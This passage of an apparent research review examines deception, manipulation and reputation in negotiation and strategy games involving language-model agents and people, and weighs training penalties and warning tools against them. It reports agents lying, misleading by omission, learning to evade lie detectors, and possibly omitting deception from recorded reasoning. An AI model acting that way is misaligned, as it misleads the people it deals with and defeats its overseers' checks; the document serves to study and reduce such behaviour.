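This does not contradict the earlier finding about disclosure. Everyone who played with GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI, so the experiment could not measure how they would have treated it if they had thought it was human. The groups also differed in other ways. People with a human partner had 40 seconds to chat before each round and took part in Birmingham, while those who chatted with the AI had 120 seconds and took part in Lancaster.

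### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People may defect against a machine because they fear it will defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) separated these motives in nine experiments where people played once and knew whether their partner was an AI.

In one version of the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player faces no risk, so fear of being exploited cannot explain a selfish choice.

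Among Americans in the second role, 75% chose the equal split with a human partner, but only 34% with an AI. They had not expected the AI to be more selfish, since 83% had predicted that it would cooperate and 79% had predicted that a human would. In the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperative partner, people cooperated about as often with an AI (80%) as with a person (86%). So people seem to have exploited the AI to gain points rather than to beat a machine. In another game, people who exploited a kind AI felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a kind person.

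Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan.

| Choice to cooperate | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

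The Japanese participants did not treat the AI significantly worse than they treated people, although the ten-point gap in the Trust game could reflect a small effect. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans who did the same. People's readiness to exploit machines therefore varies, and results from one country may not apply in another.

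Some of this behaviour may be reasonable, because a program has no use for money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reports that people mostly did not care about a machine's payoff when it went to nobody or to the machine itself. Many treated a machine as they would a person only when a human received its payoff. But Karpus and colleagues found exploitation in the Trust game even when they told people that the AI was earning money for an institution. This matters for agents that bargain on somebody's behalf, since a person who cheats the agent also cheats its user. Karpus and colleagues did not test an AI whose earnings went to a particular individual.

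### Reputation among language-model agents

Language models also behave differently when they expect to meet a partner again. In the contract experiments by Sajja and colleagues, telling models they would meet their partner again was one of the instructions that greatly reduced breaches. A reputation system goes further by giving agents a record of how others have behaved.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested a reputation system in a game where agents build industry and armies while using up a shared natural resource. If the resource runs out, everybody loses. The agents can announce whom they will attack next, and in some versions they see how well their neighbours' past announcements matched what those neighbours then did. The researchers also falsely told the agents that green energy would make the resource grow back.

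Agents made deceptive announcements even without permission to lie. Explicit permission mainly led to more bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayals. Agents used up less of the resource when they had both reputation records and information about how much was left. Bhandary and colleagues attribute a drop in lying to the information about the resource, so the effect of the reputation records alone is unclear.

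A record of this kind counts broken commitments, so it penalises honest changes of plan and misses deception that involves no false announcement. The Learned Deviator showed that even a near-perfect record is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has much more to gain from breaking a commitment.

Experiments among language models may also be a poor guide to how reputation works with people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models with fixed partners and with partners that changed between rounds. In both settings, every model's cooperation rate differed from people's.

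### One model, many copies

A person's reputation is attached to one individual, who remembers what they did and will bear the consequences. A language model may hold thousands of conversations at once and remember none of them afterwards. Its developer can also retrain it, so a model with the same name may behave differently next month.

People can still learn what to expect from such a model. Anwar and Georgalos reset GPT-5.2's memory before each of the seven games and did not tell it how many there would be. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. People may have learned that the AI usually started by cooperating, which would mean it had gained a reputation even though it had no memory of earlier games. They may also have been learning how to play the game.

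Copies of one model also share weaknesses. Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for flaws in their bots. The experts played 35 games against each bot, always facing six identical copies, so anything they learned in one game applied to the next. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet and 22.5% against an improved imitation model, while an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%.

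A model's name is an imperfect basis for reputation, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. Long and Teplica used names to define identity in their experiments, on the grounds that future systems may consist mostly of AI agents dealing with one another. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) created agents with three personas. The "cooperative" agents always kept their promises and the "selfish" ones often broke them. A good record under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under another. A useful record would have to identify the model version, its instructions and the company or person who runs it.

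The operator matters most for deterrence. Reputation warns future partners, but it gives a player a reason to behave well only if what those partners do will affect that player. It won't affect a copy that disappears at the end of a conversation, but it will affect the operator, who has more to lose when running many copies. In the example above, one breach gained 7 points and put 52 at risk. If 1,000 copies shared a name and one copy's breach became known to all their partners, the operator would risk 52,000 points for the same gain. The operator could avoid much of that loss by relaunching the agent under a new name, unless partners can trace the new agent to the same operator.

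### Does an agent have to retaliate?

If a partner never retaliates, the threshold for δ no longer applies. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs and a 0.8 chance of meeting again, a player who always defects against such a partner expects 185 points, compared with 150 for cooperating. Raising that chance only makes defecting more profitable. Ophelia Deroy, a co-author of the Karpus studies, warns in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will cooperate no matter what.

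Wang and colleagues' experiment offers some support. They had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchange messages before choosing. In the main version, people knew whether their partners were human or AI, and each person met AI agents with only one persona. People cooperated significantly less with agents that always cooperated than people did with one another, and less still with selfish agents. With "fair" agents, which weighed both sides' interests but slightly favoured their own, they cooperated about as much as people did with one another. The key results were the same in a second version, where the researchers did not say what the partners were.

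The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. Across the three personas, people cooperated most with agents that broke their promises occasionally. The researchers did not vary promise-breaking separately, so this does not show that it helps. The fair agents also negotiated differently, and people may have responded to that. People rated the fair agents as more trustworthy than human partners.

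Other evidence suggests that people do not always exploit a partner who never retaliates. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people played repeatedly with programs, some of which the researchers presented as human. One program always cooperated. Another played tit for tat, copying the person's previous move and so punishing each defection once. The odds that a person cooperated were 2.34 times as high with the program that always cooperated as with one that chose at random, and 2.53 times as high with tit for tat, so retaliation added little.

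Retaliation can also be excessive. Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the end of the game, while people typically stopped after 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. S++ is more forgiving and punishes only prolonged defection.

An agent could protect itself and still keep every promise it makes by refusing to promise cooperation to someone who has recently cheated. None of the three personas that Wang and colleagues tested used this strategy. The agents would also have needed a record of how each person had treated other agents, because people met a new agent every round.

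## Training an agent to cooperate without manipulating people

Retaliation and reputation work only when somebody notices what an agent has done. A designer can also try to build better conduct into the agent itself, by choosing to:

- reward it for its partner's outcome as well as its own
- penalise false or misleading statements
- tie its messages to its plans
- keep its conduct close to that of people
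- make broken commitments costly.

All five have to compete with the agent's main reward, which is usually its score or its profit.

### What training for results does to honesty

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a highest price it could pay and the seller a lowest price it could accept. In some games, one side knew both limits while the other knew only its own. A separate model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even against its own interest.

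Five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were the informed side. They were dishonest, but the uninformed side still took 58% to 70% of the gains from trade. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit. It won better deals and became less honest. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, the two bargained so aggressively that their combined gains fell below those of the untrained models.

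Developers have a strong reason to train agents on economic reward. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model trained this way learned sophisticated persuasion and earned more than twice as much as leading models such as GPT-5.4.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models to win sales, votes and social media engagement. Twenty simulated readers chose one message from each pair, and the models learned to write more like the winning messages. In the version described below, the models also learned to predict the readers' reasons. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

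| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

The evidence is strongest for campaign statements, where both models got worse. Llama made about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand, and its social media posts became more accurate. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

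El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, one written before training and one after. People preferred the later pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to real readers, but the test doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

An agent can also become more deceptive without any change to the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts by describing their abilities to a client model that could not check their claims. Even without permission to deceive, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-proposal bids. They then reviewed their results and rewrote their own strategies. When deception was allowed, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims.

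Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but they gave each agent only one round of revision, which is not enough to establish stability. In their market, the client also chose a winner without seeing the work, so an honest bidder had little to gain, whatever strategy it learned.

### Rewarding the partner's outcome

In the earlier bargaining example, A and B score 6 points each if both are honest. If A falsely insists on having the hat and later "concedes" it for an extra ball, A scores 7 and B scores 5. Suppose a designer adds B's score to A's reward, multiplied by a weight β. The honest split is then worth 6 + 6β to A, and the lie is worth 7 + 5β. Honesty is better only if

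6 + 6β > 7 + 5β, or β > 1.

A would prefer not to lie only if it valued B's points more than its own. If it valued them equally, it would have no preference, because the lie only moves a point from B to A.

With a weight above 1, A would rather give B all three balls, since each is worth 1 point to both players. A would then score 4 and B 8, so the agent would badly represent anyone who sent it to bargain for them.

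A smaller weight can still prevent lies that waste value. In the version where B believes A and gives up the hat, A scores 6 and B scores only 2. A does no better than with the honest split, so any positive β makes honesty the better choice.

Rewarding the partner's outcome can also encourage an agent to mislead people for their own good. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how far a listener's beliefs were from the truth after talking with a language model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models misled listeners about as much when they played a nutritionist encouraging a patient to live healthily (0.41 on average) as when they played a seller persuading someone to view a house (0.42).

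The designer also needs to know B's outcome. B's values are private, so an agent that relies on B's reports gives B a reason to exaggerate.

### Penalising false statements

Now suppose the designer subtracts γ points whenever A makes a false statement. The lie is worth 7 + 5β − γ, so honesty is better if

γ > 1 − β.

The penalty has to exceed 1 point if A cares only about its own score, but only half a point if β = 0.5.

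This assumes that somebody detects every lie. If a detector catches lies with probability p, the expected penalty is pγ, so γ must exceed (1 − β)/p. If the detector catches one lie in four and β = 0, the penalty must exceed 4 points. Outside research games, the designer may not know A's real values and may have to rely on another model's judgement.

The calculation also assumes that A can't tell which lies will go undetected, but training can teach it to. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that models trained with a lie detector sometimes became honest and sometimes learned to deceive without triggering it. Honesty was more likely when the detector was accurate and the training kept the model close to an honest starting point.

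A can get past even a perfect lie detector by telling the truth selectively. The hat is worth 3 points to A, each book 2 and each ball 1, so A can truthfully say, "The hat is worth more to me than anything else here." If B concludes that A will never give up the hat, A can still trade it for the extra ball and score 7, so the penalty would have changed A's wording but not the outcome.

### Deception without a false statement

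A designer who wants to penalise such cases needs a definition of deception that doesn't depend on false statements. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use one that Ward and other colleagues developed. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision
2. T believes φ, and φ is false
3. S does not believe φ.

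Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy, meaning it would have been willing to choose a different policy if the outcome had been certain anyway.

Suppose an agent plans to attack Munich and withholds the message "I'm moving to Munich" because sending it would lower its score. Cicero's value filter can block messages for this reason. Let φ be "Munich is safe". Germany leaves the city undefended but would have defended it had it known the plan, so Germany believes φ, which is false. The agent doesn't believe φ, since it is acting on its plan to attack. It also intends Germany's decision, because if Germany were certain to leave Munich open, sending the message wouldn't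 lower the agent's score and the agent would have no reason to withhold it.

All three conditions hold, so withholding the message is deception even if everything the agent said was true. If Germany had suspected an attack and defended Munich, it would not have held the false belief, and the agent would only have attempted to deceive it.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation through four features rather than one strict definition. The withheld message clearly has three of them:

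- **Incentive:** the agent's score improves if Germany leaves Munich open.
- **Intent:** the agent selects its messages by predicting their effect on Germany.
- **Covertness:** Germany doesn't know that the agent is doing this.

The fourth feature, harm, depends on what the outcome is compared with. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Germany would have been better off with the warning, but perhaps no better off if the agent had never considered sending one. Whether withholding the warning was harmful therefore depends on whether Germany was entitled to it, and Diplomacy players normally aren't entitled to warnings.

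Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, and classify open pressure as coercion if the person doesn't accept it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against relying too heavily on covertness, because guilt trips and other emotional pressure can be manipulative even when they are open. A training penalty that covered only hidden influence would miss these tactics.

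Omission is common in practice. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four models each chose one of four rooms. Three rooms contained food, worth 2 points to a model that was alone there and less if others chose the same room. A model that chose the fourth, the "death room", lost a point. One model knew which room this was and was told the information was secret. *Four Bridges* defines deception broadly, to include leaving others uninformed.

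By that definition, the informed models deceived the others in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. But the researchers put only one game in the category of false statements about a room's safety or the model's own knowledge. The models usually suggested the death room to somebody else or kept quiet while another player planned to enter it, so a penalty for false statements would have done very little to stop them.

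The researchers then told all the players that one of them knew which room was the death room, without saying who. Deception fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Casey and colleagues think the other players' questions were a major reason. But the number of games with false statements rose from one to 42, mostly because informed models denied knowing anything. Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of these games. Questioning can therefore lead a model that would have stayed silent to either answer honestly or lie, though a lie is at least easier to penalise than silence.

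### Penalising false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model with a penalty based on what its listener ended up believing. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of messages.

Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and a buyer starts out 50% sure that it is large and 50% sure that it has a garage. The total distance from the truth is 1.0. If the seller calls the house "spacious" and the buyer becomes 90% sure that it is large, the distance rises to 1.4, so the message scores 0.4. A true but misleading remark with the same effect would get the same score.

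The measure correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive 60 conversations were, compared with 0.61 for counting false statements. It still misses some omissions. For example, if the seller never mentions the garage and the buyer still thinks there is a 50% chance that there is one, the silence adds nothing to the score.

In the house-viewing task, the trained model scored 0.11 for belief misalignment, 78% lower than the standard version of the same model, which scored 0.49. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Honesty may not have caused that loss, because a version trained only to maximise task reward, using a different algorithm, also scored 0.40. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same task with a simulated buyer, so the result does not show how it would behave with real people.

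Training a model to win people's approval does not replace penalising deception. Abdulhai and colleagues compared raw language models with versions tuned to follow instructions, partly by learning from human ratings. For the largest Llama model they tested, tuning lowered belief misalignment from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task but raised it from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house-viewing task.

### Plans, human conduct and the cost of a breach

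Checking A's messages against its plan would catch the false claim about the hat but not the true remark about its value. A could also learn to evade this check by changing its plans. It might plan to refuse any deal without the hat, truthfully say so, and then drop the plan once B made a concession. Cicero, too, could change its plans after sending a message. To prevent this, a designer would have to penalise changes of plan that the agent could have foreseen, or require the agent to tell its partner about them.

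Written reasoning is a weaker substitute for a plan. The models in *Four Bridges* wrote out private reasoning before acting, but Casey and colleagues did not use it to classify behaviour. A model may leave deception out of its written reasoning if it has information that the reasoning is being recorded.

Anchoring an agent to human conduct makes lies rarer if people seldom tell them, but it doesn't rule them out. Suppose people would tell A's lie 3% of the time, and it gains A 1 point. Under the piKL formula, the odds that A lies are

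(0.03/0.97) × exp(1/λ),

with λ measured in points. If λ = 1, A lies about 8% of the time. If λ = 0.2, it lies 82% of the time. A designer who weakens the anchor to improve the agent's bargaining therefore also makes it more likely to lie.

The choice of conversations to imitate also matters. In the house-viewing task, Abdulhai and colleagues found that training a model on a filtered set of conversations, rather than the full set, lowered belief misalignment from 0.37 to 0.25 without reducing its task reward. Those conversations came from language models, but a designer could filter human negotiations in a similar way. The benefit may involve a trade-off, since El and Zou cite research in which keeping a model close to its original version reduced both harmful behaviour and performance.

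Punishing breaches protects a partner only against broken agreements, so A's lie about the hat, which breaks no agreement, would go unpunished. Punishment deters a breach if the probability of detection multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the gain from the breach. The agents that sanctioned deal-breakers in Diplomacy showed that this can work, but the Learned Deviator learned to wait until its partners could no longer punish it.

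The table compares the five choices, with the two kinds of penalty on separate lines.

| Choice | A's lie about the hat | A's true but misleading remark | A sincere promise that A later breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward B's outcome | Stops it if β > 1 | Stops it if β > 1 | Stops the breach if B's loss, times β, exceeds A's gain |
| Penalise false statements | Stops it if the expected penalty exceeds 1 − β | No effect | No effect |
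| Penalise false beliefs | Can stop it | Can stop it | Only if the measure covers what B believes about A's future actions |
| Tie messages to plans | Stops it, unless A changes its plans to suit | No effect | No effect |
| Anchor to human conduct | Makes it rarer if people seldom do it | The same | The same |
| Make breaches costly | No effect | No effect | Stops it if detection is likely and the loss is large enough |

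No single choice covers all three columns reliably. Penalising false beliefs in the other person comes closest, but it depends on an accurate model of what that person thinks.

### Warning the person

People can also have tools of their own to help them judge an offer. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built one for Diplomacy called CTRL-D, which looks for offers that are too good to be true. It uses Cicero's estimates of each player's future score to calculate three quantities:

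- **Bait:** how much the recipient would gain by accepting, if the proposer kept their word.
- **Switch:** how much worse off the recipient would be after accepting if the proposer betrayed them instead.
- **Edge:** how much a proposer who planned a betrayal would gain if the recipient accepted.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for help. If Austria keeps its word, Italy can expect a score of 0.20 by helping and 0.15 by following its own plan, so the bait is 0.05. If Italy helps and Austria attacks, Italy's score falls from 0.20 to 0.08, so the switch is 0.12. If Austria attacks, it scores 0.17 with Italy's help and 0.10 without it, so the edge is 0.07.

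These numbers measure how tempting a betrayal would be, but they don't show whether Austria intends one. CTRL-D therefore feeds them and the message's text into a classifier trained on games in which people labelled their own lies.

| Detector, tested on 1,000 messages with 80 lies | Share of its warnings that were correct | Share of lies it caught |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to judge each message | 10% | 55% |

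The 95% figure is uncertain because CTRL-D gave only 20 warnings, 19 of them correct. On a larger collection of games without lie labels, reviewers compared the messages it flagged with the senders' orders and judged 73% of the warnings correct. The language model flagged nearly half of all messages, which would make its warnings useless during a game.

A player learns very little when CTRL-D gives no warning. Of the 980 messages it did not flag, 61 (6.2%) were lies, compared with 8% of all messages. Two thirds of these missed lies contained no specific move that CTRL-D could analyse. If players took the absence of a warning as a sign of honesty, the tool could leave them easier to deceive than they were without it.

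Wongkamjan and colleagues hope the warnings will make players stop and question suspicious offers, but have not yet tested this with people. Accuracy alone can't show whether the warnings help, because players might ignore correct ones or refuse good offers because of a false one.

A warning can also come from another player, and honest warnings don't always work. In *Four Bridges*, at least one uninformed model entered the death room in 81% of the games where the informed model had openly identified it, compared with 95% of the other games. Models that openly questioned an honest warning entered the room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that didn't. When everyone knew that one player had the information, somebody entered the room in only one of 229 games with an honest informed model. The warnings may have been more believable because the players knew that somebody could give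 one.

### Deception that players have accepted

There is a good case for letting agents deceive in games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes deception and betrayal as necessary both for mastering Diplomacy and for enjoying it. Players have accepted that others may mislead them, and they risk little more than losing. An agent that announced every attack would be a dull opponent and poor practice for playing against people. Casey and colleagues accept that dishonesty was a rational strategy under their rules, and that models may take deception less seriously in a game than in real use.

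The main objection to letting an agent manipulate people in a game is that it may learn to do so elsewhere. This was not a concern with Libratus, which could only play poker. But a company may use the same general-purpose language model to play games and to negotiate with customers.

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves in unrelated areas. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed in that setting, much as the rules of Diplomacy allow lying. Models trained this way behaved well on ordinary questions but badly on questions containing cues from the training.

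*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that such models behave worse the more closely a new prompt resembles their training data. The average correlation between distance from the training data and bad behaviour was −0.73. If the same holds for games, a model that learned to bluff in a bargaining game would be more likely to bluff in a real negotiation than when helping with a recipe. The experiments used plainly harmful training data, so they are only indirect evidence about games.

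Experiments with games give mixed evidence on whether learned deception generalizes. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model on games in which some players have hidden roles. In those roles, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. The model seems to have learned how to fool one opponent rather than how to deceive in general. Ying and colleagues, by contrast, report that their agents' deceptive strategies carried over to new bidding tasks better than honest ones did. Neither result shows how a model trained in games would treat people outside them.

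Honesty can also carry over to new settings. Casey and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B that other researchers had trained to be honest in settings other than *Four Bridges*. It deceived the other players in 6% of games, compared with 86% for the original model. It also had a food room to itself in 37% of games, down from 80%, partly because the other players could act on its warnings before it claimed a room.

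Withholding permission to lie does not reliably keep agents honest. In the resource game that Bhandary and colleagues tested, agents departed from 65% of their announcements when they had permission to lie and from 44% when they did not. A developer who wants a model to bluff in games would therefore need to test whether it stays honest elsewhere, especially in negotiations that resemble those games. Using a separate model for the games would avoid the problem.
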